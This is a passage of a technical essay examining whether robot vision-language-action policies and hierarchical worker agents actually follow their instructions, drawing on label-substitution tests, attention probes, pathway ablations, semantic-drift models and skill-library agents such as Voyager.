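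Imitation learning maximises the log probability of the recorded actions. On that measure, the best policy that uses both the scene and the label beats the best policy that uses only the scene by exactly I(a; ℓ | v) per run. Most of this gain comes early in a run, because once the arm is halfway to the cabinet, the camera image shows which task the demonstrator was doing.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why VLAs neglect their instructions. It concludes that when H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, the model can't learn any dependence on the words beyond what the scene already provides. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because when each scene has only one instruction, a policy that uses the words and a policy that ignores them fit the recordings equally well. Which one training produces then depends on other things, such as the network's design and what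 it learned beforehand.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this weaker reading in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained several vision-language-action models (VLAs) on the same recordings of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then tested them with each instruction paired with the other task's angle. In 99% of these runs, π0 went for the bowl that had matched the camera angle in training. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of runs, so a policy can avoid a shortcut without doing what its label says.

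Lian and colleagues measured how well a policy performs without a label. They trained a vision-language-action model on camera images alone and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for a model given instructions. They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each.

| LIBERO suite | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
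|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Object, Spatial and Long suites, each scene belongs to one task. In the Goal suite, the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer serves many tasks, and the model without instructions did about as well as one that picks one of ten tasks at random. The bound predicts this pattern, and it also implies that a success rate above 90% on the Object suite is almost no evidence that a policy uses its instructions, while the same rate on the Goal suite is good evidence.

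This experiment shows where a label is unnecessary, but not whether a model trained with labels ignores them. Testing that requires changing the labels after the model is trained.

### Changing the label and nothing else

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four policies. π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 are VLAs, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

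The simulated tests used LIBERO-Object, where a robot arm puts a grocery item in a basket, in ten scenes with six items each. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the item named in the instruction, so that "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk was visible, within reach, and had appeared in the training data. They recorded which item the robot clearly went for and whether it completed the task with that item. They also ran the two VLAs on physical robots in six scenes.

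| Policy and setting | Went for the old target | Went for the named item | Completed the task with the old target | Completed the task with the named item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| π0.5, physical | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, physical | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
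| LingBot-VA, simulated | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |

In simulation, robots went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the item in the instruction in only 0.5% to 13.0%. Physical robots behaved similarly. Lack of skill doesn't explain these results, since GR00T N1.7 put the old target in the basket about nine times out of ten. All those runs would have counted in favour of the label if the word "ketchup" had still been in the instruction.

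Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the instructions and measured success at the original task. One version replaced object names with random nouns, and the other replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, built from templates that could produce "Find the rusty umbrella and bring it to the volcano". On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of runs with the proper instruction, 96.6% with random nouns and 64.9% with random sentences. On the Goal suite, the corresponding rates were 98.0%, 81.5% and 11.7%.

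Replacing the instruction with nonsense cut success by a third, so the words do affect the robot. But that drop doesn't show that the robot follows its instructions. On LIBERO-Object, where only the item's name differs between the tasks' instructions, changing that name to a random noun lowered π0.5's success by less than two percentage points. A test of whether the robot follows instructions needs a sensible alternative that it could carry out in the same scene.

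Fang, Feng and colleagues had already found this kind of failure in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026). They built LIBERO-CF, a set of alternative, feasible instructions for LIBERO scenes. When Zhang, Li and colleagues reran it with π0.5 in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), the robot on average first closed its gripper on the requested object in 17.7% of episodes and completed the task in 12.3%. In the part based on LIBERO-Object, it first closed its gripper on the requested object in only 7.4% of episodes.

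### Where does the label go?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether robots reach for the wrong item because information about the requested item is lost between the network's input and the robot's action. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. They averaged the activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 across the positions of the instruction's words and trained a probe to identify the requested item. The data covered 60 combinations of scene and item in simulation and 36 on the physical robots. On examples not used in training, the probe was right almost every time, even though the robots usually reached for something else.

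This rules out the complete loss of the name, but that was never very likely. The probe reads the positions where the word "milk" entered the network, and it would be odd for a network to erase the word there. Jiang and colleagues warn that the probes don't show that the policy uses the name or matches it to the right object, in this case the milk carton on the table.

Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the actions. The models are transformers, which split their inputs into small units called tokens. Each part of the network weights the signals from these tokens by an amount called attention. For each action, the researchers added up the attention-weighted signals from every input token and compared their sizes. In π0.5, instruction tokens supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of the total on LIBERO, 9.7% on the physical robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. In GR00T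 N1.7, their share was between about 12% and 23.4%.

These shares are hard to interpret. An image produces hundreds of tokens and a short instruction only a few, so we would expect the words to have a small share even in a robot that follows instructions. The words can also act indirectly, by changing what the image tokens contain, and this method counts that effect as visual. Gerigk and colleagues found another reason for caution when they penalised attention to images during training. The instruction then accounted for over 90% of the combined effect of instruction and camera angle on the network's internal action features in every model they tested. Yet π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of the conflicting runs, and π0.5 in 79%.

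Jiang and colleagues also changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce in one example, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it. They then compared π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 before and after training on robot data. After training, the activity at the instruction's words varied more with the scene and less with the requested item. They don't claim that any of these measurements identifies the cause of the failure.

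### Going to where the object used to be

The label-substitution results suggest that the robot ignores the name it is given, but Zhang and colleagues found that some vision-language-action models respond strongly to the name and still go to the wrong object. In the LIBERO-Object demonstrations, each item is in the same place whenever it is the target, which they call its training place. The demonstrations are therefore consistent with both "go to the butter" and "go to where the butter usually is".

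Zhang and colleagues describe two shortcuts that a policy can learn from such recordings. A policy with a *scene shortcut* goes where the scene's usual task would take it, regardless of the instruction. A policy with an *instruction shortcut* goes to where the object named in the instruction was during training, even if something else is there now.

Moving the object does not by itself show which shortcut a policy is using. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction, five of the six VLAs they tested closed the gripper at the requested object's training location in 796 of 800 episodes and never closed it on the object. Either shortcut would produce this result, because the scene's usual task and the instruction were both associated with that location in training.

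Changing the instruction can show whether a sub-policy responds to the name or to the scene, provided each would send the gripper to a different place. Zhang and colleagues chose five scenes in which the requested object's location, its location in training and the usual target's location were all different. The place where the gripper first closes then shows which of the three the policy goes to.

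| Policy | Episodes | Usual target's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Only two of these 1,000 episodes ended with the gripper on the right object. Yet changing the name redirected π0 almost every time, but had no visible effect on OpenVLA-OFT. π0 would therefore pass a test that checked only whether behaviour changed with the label. It should fail, because it reaches for the spot where the named object usually stands rather than for the object itself.

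The table also shows that models with the same design can differ in how much they follow the scene. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment, but a differently trained copy in the table mostly followed the scene.

The result for π0.5 is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' test. The robot went for the old target in 18% of trials here and 86.5% in theirs. The choice of scenes may explain some of the gap. LIBERO-Object has only two training places, so the old and new targets often share one, and then both shortcuts lead to the old target. Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases. But Jiang and colleagues' figures for the old and new targets add up to 99.5%, which leaves almost no trials for a third object, though the instruction shortcut should have led to one fairly often. The two groups also scored different events, a clear approach in one study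 and the first closing of the gripper in the other. Someone would have to run both tests on the same copy of π0.5 to settle this. Both studies found that on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 seldom goes for the object it is told to pick up.

### Two routes from the words to the arm

Zhang and colleagues then tested for causal effects by blocking parts of the network. In π0.5, an instruction can affect the actions along two routes. On the *grounding pathway*, information passes from the instruction to the image tokens and then to the action tokens. On the *direct pathway*, it passes from the instruction to the action tokens without going through the image tokens.

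They blocked each route in 200 episodes in which the target had been moved. They did not count a grasp of the right object if that object now stood at a position used in training for another task, because a shortcut might have led the robot there by luck.

| Blocked route | First grasp on the moved object | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
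| Direct pathway | 64 of 200 | 81 of 200 |
| Both | 4 of 200 | 8 of 200 |

The task counts include cases that the strict first-grasp count excludes, and runs in which the robot recovered from a wrong first grasp.

The same words therefore help the robot find the moved object through the image, but also send it back to the object's old place through the direct pathway. In the original scenes, both routes lead to the same spot, so the conflict is hidden. Even with the direct pathway blocked, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in those scenes.

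Zhang and colleagues also gave the two routes different instructions. In the orange juice task, the image tokens received no instruction, and the direct pathway received an instruction for a second object. The gripper first closed at the second object's training location in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when neither route received an instruction. This is stronger evidence than a probe or an attention share because the researchers changed the information on one route and saw the arm's destination change.

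They also measured attention from the object's name to the image. In π0.5, this attention mostly followed an object when it was moved. Averaged over nine moved objects, it was 6.4 times as strong on the object as on the image in general. In π0, the ratio was 0.8, and blocking the direct pathway did not make the robot reach the moved object. Two robots that make the same mistake may therefore need different fixes.

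BBQ sauce was an exception even in π0.5, because another object's name drew more attention to the bottle than "BBQ sauce" did. Jiang and colleagues also used BBQ sauce in their example of misdirected attention, so that example may not be typical of the model.

### What do repairs achieve?

LangForce changes the training objective. Lian and colleagues add a term that rewards a high value of

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v),

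where p(a | v) is the probability of the action given only the scene. The value is positive when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the scene alone does. To estimate it, the network processes each example twice during training, once with the instruction hidden from the part that produces the actions and once with it visible. After training, only the version with the visible instruction runs.

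On four tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Those scenes look different from the training recordings, so this is a real gain in generalisation. But the tests used the usual instructions, and success on those can rise for reasons other than better use of the words. The objective can also make more use of the variety in the recordings, but it can't make up for variety they lack. If the scene completely determines the instruction, log p(ℓ | v) is already 0, its highest possible value, so no action can make the difference positive.

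Gerigk and colleagues try to make the visual cue less useful. Their method, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to predict the task from the image features and trains the visual part of the network to make that classifier fail. The words then become a more reliable source of information for the action part. In the camera-angle experiment, π0's success rate when the instruction and angle conflicted rose from 0% to 48%, and the rate at which it followed the angle fell from 99% to 0%. Its success with the familiar pairings hardly changed.

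π0.5 was harder to repair. Task scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, while in the third the robot still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. Average success with familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. In a RoboTwin task where the background colour gave away the instruction, scrubbing raised π0.5's success in conflicting runs from 0% to 39%, but its success with familiar pairings fell from 97% to 57%.

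The best results came from a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. During training, the cup's colour and a towel in the background always matched the instruction. When these cues no longer matched it, a SmolVLA variant followed the cues every time and never succeeded, while the scrubbed version succeeded in every run. Probes could still identify the task from the images after scrubbing, so the cues were still in the network but no longer controlled the arm. However, Gerigk and colleagues trained only one copy per condition, and all their experiments involve just two tasks at a time.

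Zhang and colleagues' repair works at run time and needs no further training. Like the drawer robot's policy, π0.5 turns random noise into actions in small steps, and at each step the network predicts a direction of change, u. By blocking each pathway and comparing predictions, Zhang and colleagues estimate the grounding pathway's contribution g and the direct pathway's contribution d. They then replace u with

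u + 5g − d.

This strengthens the influence of the object's visible position and removes the bias towards its old position. On LIBERO-Object with moved targets, the rate of first grasps on the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each query to the network took about 50% longer.

The repair depends on whether the network can find the object. The robot's first grasp landed on the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from 0, but for BBQ sauce the count stayed at 0. Gains were smaller when the instruction changed and the scene did not. Across three LIBERO suites, the share of first grasps or contacts on the right object rose from 44.6% to 50.4%.

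Fang and colleagues had proposed a simpler kind of guidance, which compares predictions with and without the instruction and amplifies the whole difference. This strengthens the instruction shortcut along with everything else the instruction changes. When the alphabet soup was moved, this guidance cut first grasps on the soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. On LIBERO-CF, it raised first grasps on the requested object from 17.7% to 24.7%. Zhang and colleagues' method did better but still reached only 30.9%.

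### From imitation to workers under a manager

Training by reward does not remove the ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping competently over the obstacles. The label "get the coin" would have fit the agent's behavior during training, when going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward. CoinRun gives the agent no instructions, so the experiment does not test whether a sub-policy responds to its name. Putting the coin in random positions in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake less common.

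The bound also applies to a worker in a hierarchy, with ℓ as the manager's label and v as the worker's observation. Suppose the worker observes everything the manager observes, and a competent manager always picks the same skill in the same state. Then H(ℓ | v) is zero, and a worker that ignores its labels can do as well in training as one that uses them. The difference would show only when the manager began choosing differently, or when an engineer attached a new manager to the old worker.

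Hierarchical training can also discourage a worker from ignoring its label. A manager that explores will sometimes give unusual labels in familiar states, and hindsight relabelling attaches many different goals to similar starting points. If the worker's reward depends on the label, as it does in HIRO, ignoring the label then lowers that reward. The Goal suite is the closest equivalent among the imitation experiments, and policies could not do well on it without their instructions. Classical options avoid the problem altogether because each has its own policy.

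The VLA results therefore show that a capable worker can ignore or misuse its label while scoring above 90%, but they don't show how often workers in trained hierarchies do so. A figure like 86.5% depends on recordings that paired each scene with one task. VLAs also usually receive one instruction for a whole task, while a worker may receive a new label every few seconds, when its previous subtask is half finished. That could make the next label easier to guess from the scene, or harder if the manager often changes course. Measuring how often a worker ignores or misuses its label would require running label substitution on it in states it reaches under its own manager.

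## Do names keep their meaning between a manager and a worker?

A manager can adapt to its worker's mistakes. If it learns from the task's return, it learns what each label makes the worker do, whatever the label means in English, so it will keep using a false label as long as the effect is useful. The pair can therefore perform well with labels that would mislead anyone who read them.

### Swapping "open door" and "push box"

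Suppose a robot has to get down a corridor. In half of the episodes a closed door blocks the way, and in the other half a box does. The manager looks at the corridor and sends either "open door" or "push box". The worker succeeds in 90% of its attempts to open a door and 80% of its attempts to push a box aside, and using the wrong skill achieves nothing. The robot earns 1 for getting through. With true labels, the expected return is

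0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85.

If the two labels are swapped inside the worker, "open door" makes it push boxes and "push box" makes it open doors. The return drops to 0 if the manager doesn't change. But a manager that is still learning will try both labels at a closed door, where "push box" yields an average reward of 0.9 and "open door" yields nothing. It learns to use "push box" for doors and "open door" for boxes, and the return goes back to 0.85.

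This holds for any task, for the same reason that renaming an option everywhere changes nothing. If μ is the manager's policy over labels and π is the worker's policy over actions, the worker takes action a in state s with probability

Σ_ℓ μ(ℓ | s) π(a | s, ℓ).

Swapping the labels in both the manager and the worker only reorders this sum, so the task's return is the same with the true labels as with the swapped ones. This also holds for the whole sequence of actions when a label lasts for many steps.

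The swap causes problems when someone replaces the manager or the worker. A new manager that takes the labels literally, or a person typing commands, would send "open door" to a worker that pushes boxes. The worker is also free to swap meanings only if nothing else in its training depends on the labels. In HIRO, for example, the worker gets its own reward for reaching the requested state, and it would lose that reward after a swap. FeUdal Networks also trains the two levels separately to keep the manager's goals meaningful.

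### How a true label can become false

Training might swap labels even though engineers don't do so on purpose. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies agents in which a manager (the "instructor") sends instructions in English and a worker (the "executor") turns them into actions. Both levels learn together from the task's reward. Semantic drift occurs when this training moves the worker's response to a message away from the message's ordinary meaning.

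Their mathematical model is a signalling game. The manager sees a triangle or a square with equal probability and sends "push red" or "push blue". The worker sees only the message and pushes a button. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the worker pushes red after a triangle or blue after a square.

Let x be the probability that the manager sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Let y be the probability that the worker pushes the button named in the message. The pair earns its reward when the manager and the worker are both right or both wrong, so the expected reward is

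J = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

J reaches its maximum of 1 at x = y = 1, where every message is true, and at x = y = 0, where every message is false.

Training by gradient ascent, in very small steps, changes the two probabilities at the rates

dx/dt = 2y − 1 and dy/dt = 2x − 1.

(The proof by Jacob and colleagues has half these rates, which changes the speed of learning but not where it ends.) Adding the two equations gives

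d(x + y − 1)/dt = 2(x + y − 1),

so x + y − 1 moves away from zero in whichever direction it started. Subtracting them shows that the difference between x and y shrinks. If x + y starts above 1, both probabilities end at 1, and if it starts below 1, both end at 0.

Suppose the worker starts out usually taking messages literally (y = 0.7), but the manager starts out usually sending false ones (x = 0.2). The worker then gains by reading messages backwards, and the manager gains by sending truer ones. But y falls faster than x rises, and it drops below one half before x reaches one half. From then on the manager gains by sending false messages instead, and both probabilities go to 0. The expected reward rises throughout, from 0.38 to 1, so an engineer watching the training curve would see only improvement.

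In this game, a worker drifts only if its manager starts out quite bad. For a worker at y = 0.7, the manager has to start below x = 0.3, so a manager that picks its messages at random (x = 0.5) doesn't cause drift.

### Why a second task can help

Jacob and colleagues then add a second task with the opposite rewards, blue after a triangle and red after a square. The same worker serves both tasks, but each task has its own manager. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two managers' probabilities of sending "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, which is now the wrong choice in the second task. The average reward over the two tasks is

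J = ½ [ x₁y + (1 − x₁)(1 − y) + x₂(1 − y) + (1 − x₂)y ],

and gradient ascent gives

dx₁/dt = y − ½, dx₂/dt = ½ − y, dy/dt = x₁ − x₂.

If the managers start out identical, x₁ − x₂ is zero and the worker doesn't change at first. One manager is as wrong at its task as the other is right, so the reward from reading messages backwards in one task cancels the loss in the other. Meanwhile, if the worker is mostly literal, x₁ rises and x₂ falls, and their difference then pushes y up. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0.2 and y = 0.7, the values that led to drift with one task, training on both tasks ends with every message true. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the managers start out identical and y starts above one half.

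In the theorem, multitask training only preserves a meaning that the worker already mostly has, so something else, usually human examples, has to supply that meaning first. Swapped messages still earn full reward in both tasks, so a worker that started at y = 0.3 would end up with every message reversed. The tasks must also differ in the right way, since two copies of the same task don't prevent drift. The result also depends on where the managers start. If x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.8, both managers are mostly wrong at their own tasks at first, and a worker that starts at y = 0.7 drifts. Jacob and colleagues stress that these are the simplest possible agents, with one number each.

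### Spearmen and swordsmen

They tested the idea on larger networks in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. An earlier project had recorded pairs of people playing together, one writing instructions such as "attack with dragon" and the other carrying them out. The records contain 76,045 instructions with the actions that followed. The manager and the worker first learned to imitate these people. The manager could choose only from the 500 most common instructions, so its sentences stayed grammatical and only their meaning could drift.

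The agent then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. One worker trained on the original game with a single manager. Another trained with three managers, one for each of three versions of the game in which units had different strengths against one another.

Jacob and colleagues tested for drift by replacing each worker's manager with the manager trained only to imitate people. The table shows how often the agents won the original game.

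| Manager | Single-task worker | Multitask worker |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| Its own, after three times as much training | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| Imitates people | 48.4% | 60.7% |
| Imitates people, worker trained three times as long | 59.2% | 67.2% |

The multitask worker did better than the single-task worker with the unfamiliar manager, which Jacob and colleagues take as a sign of less drift. That reading is open to doubt, because the multitask worker also did better with its own manager, and switching managers lowered the two workers' win rates by similar amounts, 17.3 and 15.8 percentage points. Some of the loss must also come from the imitating manager's weaker strategy. The effect of longer training is better evidence of drift. It raised the single-task pair's win rate by about 21 points, but the same worker gained only about 11 points under the imitating manager, so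 roughly half of the improvement depended on the manager it had trained with.

Jacob and colleagues ran a more direct test that did not depend on the game's outcome. They sent each worker randomly chosen instructions to build a named unit and recorded which unit it built. For each name, they calculated the share of results that were the wrong unit, then added these shares across all names. A perfectly literal worker would score 0. The single-task worker scored 2.98 and the multitask worker 1.98. Each name can add at most 1 to this total, so the single-task worker's errors were equivalent to about three names never producing the right unit. Multitask training reduced the errors by a third, but many remained. The comparison covers only these two workers, so some of the errors may date from the imitation stage, before any drift could begin.

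In MiniRTS, "swordman" changed its meaning most. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen in the game, so a worker that misread an order for a swordsman and built a spearman tended to win more often. The worker could gain this way even when the manager's message was clear. The signalling game leaves out this cause of drift. There, a worker learns to misread messages because the manager usually sends the wrong one.

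These older experiments used networks with fewer than three million parameters each, far fewer than the models that now serve as managers and workers. The amounts of drift may not be the same in larger models, but the algebra of the swapped labels applies to networks of any size.

### Freezing the worker

A worker cannot drift once it has stopped learning. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), the worker first learns to follow fairly simple commands by imitating people in simulated 3-D environments. The worker is then fixed, and a manager learns to send it commands, partly from the task reward and partly by imitating commands that people gave.

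If the worker is frozen, each command keeps the meaning it had at the end of the worker's training, but the manager can still learn to misuse the commands. If the worker happened to open doors when told "push box", the task reward would teach the manager to send "push box" when it faces a closed door. Training the manager to imitate people would discourage this, because people facing a closed door would ask for it to be opened. Which effect is stronger depends on the weights given to reward and imitation in training, and on how much reward the misused command brings.

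### A manager that means what it says

Many recent robots have a manager that is never trained on the worker's results. The manager is a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. It uses words in their ordinary sense because it learned them from ordinary writing, and its training can't correct for a particular worker that does something else when given the command "screw".

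*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker that repeatedly picked up the wrong object. The manager was Gemini 3.0, and the worker was a vision-language-action model trained by imitation. The worker carried out each command for 20 steps, and the manager then used a new image, along with its earlier images and commands, to choose the next command. The task was to put a screw on a plate. When the manager sent "grasp the screw", the robot picked up some corn. The manager sent a command to release the corn, which the robot did, and then sent "grasp the screw" again. The robot picked up the corn again, and on the next two attempts it picked up a mushroom.

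The manager's written reasoning correctly identified each mistake, but the manager could only respond by repeating the label that had just failed, because this version limited it to sending short subtasks such as "grasp the screw". The object's name doesn't appear in the worker's robot training data, so imitation training had never linked it to any movement.

Chen and colleagues address this problem by letting the worker accept more kinds of command. They used other models to relabel the recordings, expanding about 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands. These include tasks, subtasks, simple motions ("move left"), image coordinates ("grasp the object at" a given point), paths for the gripper, and combinations of these. If the manager detects that the robot is reaching for the corn instead of the screw, it can then give the screw's image coordinates or tell the arm to move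 up and to the left.

They tested this on ten tasks and graded each run by the share of its steps that the robot completed.

| System | Average over ten tasks | Putting the screw on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a standard VLA, with no manager | 48% | 60% |
| Manager limited to subtasks | 64% | 30% |
| Manager with richer commands | 84% | 80% |

The two versions with a manager differed only in the commands available, so the average gain of 20 points came from the wider vocabulary. On the screw task, the manager limited to subtasks did worse than no manager. This shows that a capable manager can't compensate for a worker that responds wrongly to its only useful command, but one task is too little to show that a hierarchy makes unfamiliar objects harder to handle.

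The worker already had the physical skill it needed. In another experiment, a person acted as the manager, sending a new command no more than once every two seconds. When the person could use every type of command, the robot completed nearly all of its tasks. Any single type of command also worked better than the original task descriptions.

Even "move left" leads this worker to do more than move left. With an empty gripper, the robot usually moves left and down towards something it could pick up. When it is holding an object, it may move left and up towards a container. If it is told "open gripper" near a container, it may move over the container before letting go. Chen and colleagues suggest that the worker learned from its recordings which useful actions went with such commands. This often helps, but if there are two objects on the left, "move left" could send the gripper to either.

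A sensible order can also fail because the worker has never learned to carry it out. In *TouchWorld*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from an order that is wrong for the scene. They trained a dexterous robot's planner and action policy in separate stages, then compared several planners. The best planner chose the right subtask 88% of the time, but the robot carried it out successfully only 65% of the time. That planner chose correctly 15 percentage points more often than one with no memory of earlier subtasks, but successful executions rose by only 5 points. The difference need not come from misunderstood labels, because the tasks included plugging in a power cable, and a robot can interpret that order correctly and still miss the socket.

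### A plan with almost no effect on the arm

In the screw example, the worker received the label and did the wrong thing. A worker can also do the right thing without using its manager's instructions, so the hierarchy appears to be working when it isn't.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, found this in a robot system built from the vision-language-action model π0.5. Its manager writes a plan of waypoints. Each waypoint specifies a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and the number of steps for getting there. The worker turns each waypoint into movements, but it also has access to the camera images and the original instruction. Both levels learn together within one model, from demonstrations rather than from the task's return.

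Waypoints are numbers rather than names, but a person reading the plan would still expect the arm to go to the target position. To test whether it does, Xie and colleagues replaced each target with the arm's current position, in effect telling the arm to stay still. They did not change the images, the instruction or the random noise that the worker uses to generate movements.

The change in the arm's movements was only 0.6% as large as the change from drawing new noise. Swapping the main camera image changed the movements 281% as much as new noise did, and swapping the instruction changed them 158% as much. In full runs on LIBERO's Long suite, the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time with the real plan and equally often with the erased targets. The worker evidently got its destination from the scene and the instruction, much like the policies that follow scene shortcuts.

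Xie and colleagues first tried to make the worker depend on the plan by feeding the target into every layer of its network. Erasing the target now had 348% of the effect of new noise, but success with the intact plan fell to 15%. During training, the distance from the arm to the target is almost exactly the sum of the movements the worker has to predict, so the worker can do well by dividing that distance into steps without using the images. On a real task, a worker that relies on the target in this way fails to correct small errors.

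Xie and colleagues' final version adds noise to the target during training and sometimes hides it. It also uses the new route only early in generating each movement, when the rough direction is decided. Success rose to 96.2%, and fell by 7.4 points when every target was replaced with an instruction to stay in place. Both performance and use of the plan improved, but the robot still succeeded in almost 89% of runs without the real targets. Each version was trained only once.

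Erasing a target, like replacing an instruction with nonsense, can show only that the target has some influence. A stronger test would replace the target in the plan with a different reachable position and check whether the arm went there.

### Fitting the manager's words to the worker

The repairs so far change the worker or its commands. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the manager to write sentences that match what the worker does, which resembles renaming a skill to fit its behaviour.

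Wulff and colleagues used a robot arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table. The manager breaks a goal such as lining up the blocks into steps like "move the green circle near to the green star", and the worker predicts the movement for each step. After training the two levels separately, they had the system produce several pairs of sentence and movement for the same situation. A scoring model, trained on human descriptions of recorded movements, picked out the best and worst matches. Further training made the manager more likely to produce the best-matching sentence and less likely to produce the worst.

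The results show no clear benefit from this training. The average squared error of the predicted movements was 0.046 before it and 0.045 after. Word overlap with the human descriptions, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.405 to 0.300. The drop could be harmless, since two different sentences can describe the same movement, but Wulff and colleagues give no independent evidence that the new sentences were truer. They also don't report how often the robot completed its tasks.

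Two details make the experiment hard to interpret. A scoring model given only images and text worked about as well as one that also received the movements, so the scores may have had little to do with whether the words matched the actions. The worker's predicted movements also showed almost no agreement in direction, on average, with the recorded ones, even when it received the human descriptions. Better instructions from the manager are unlikely to make a difference with a worker this inaccurate. The idea remains reasonable, but it needs a test with a worker that reliably responds to its instructions.

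### Where a false label shows up

We can compare these faults directly in the corridor example by adding a third worker to the one with true labels and the one with swapped labels. This worker ignores its labels and clears whatever is blocking the way, and it opens doors and pushes boxes as well as the others do.

| Worker | Return with a manager trained on that worker's results | Return with a manager that uses words literally | Told "push box" when a door and a box are both present |
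|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.85 | 0.85 | Pushes the box |
| Swapped labels | 0.85 | 0 | Opens the door |
| Ignores labels | 0.85 | 0.85 | Does whatever it would have done if told "open door" |

If the manager learned from the worker's results, the return is the same in every row, so it can't be used to check the labels. If the manager uses words literally, the swap causes an obvious failure, as happened with the screw. Training the levels separately therefore helps an engineer see that something is wrong before anyone relies on the label. But a literal manager doesn't expose a worker that ignores its labels, just as high success rates didn't expose the unused waypoints. Detecting such a worker requires substituting labels in a scene that allows more than one action, or comparing the robot's actions with its plan during the run.

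The two kinds of manager may not stay separate. Chen and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to teach vision-language models which commands work on a given worker. Their robot would probably complete more tasks, since its manager could learn to point to the screw instead of sending "grasp the screw". But if "grasp the corn" made the worker fetch the screw, the same training would teach the manager to use that command to get the screw, and a person reading the commands would think the robot was trying to get the corn.

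## Do skills stored as code or text do what their descriptions say?

Like the manager in the screw example, many agents built on language models choose skills by taking their names literally. They also write the skills themselves, saving each one in a library as a program or a page of instructions, with a name and a short description. When a new task arrives, the system turns the task and the descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It retrieves the few skills whose embeddings are closest to the task's, and the agent runs the program or reads the instructions while it works.

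Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) made this design well known with *Voyager*, an agent that plays Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for a task such as crafting a stone pickaxe, Voyager runs the program in the game, and GPT-4 revises it in response to error messages. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 receives the task and a text description of the player's state, including the inventory, and judges whether the task is complete. If GPT-4 answers yes, Voyager adds the program to its library. Voyager involves no reinforcement learning, since GPT-4's weights never change.

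This self-verification is most reliable when the inventory shows whether the task succeeded, as it does for a pickaxe. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to recognise a spider's string as a sign that the player had killed a spider, an error that nothing flags. A false description can also be stored after a correct verdict, because one approved run is enough. Suppose a program described as "find and mine iron" only digs straight ahead, and on its first run it happens to hit iron. The check would rightly approve that run, but the description would be false almost everywhere else.

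### What an engineer learns by reading open_door

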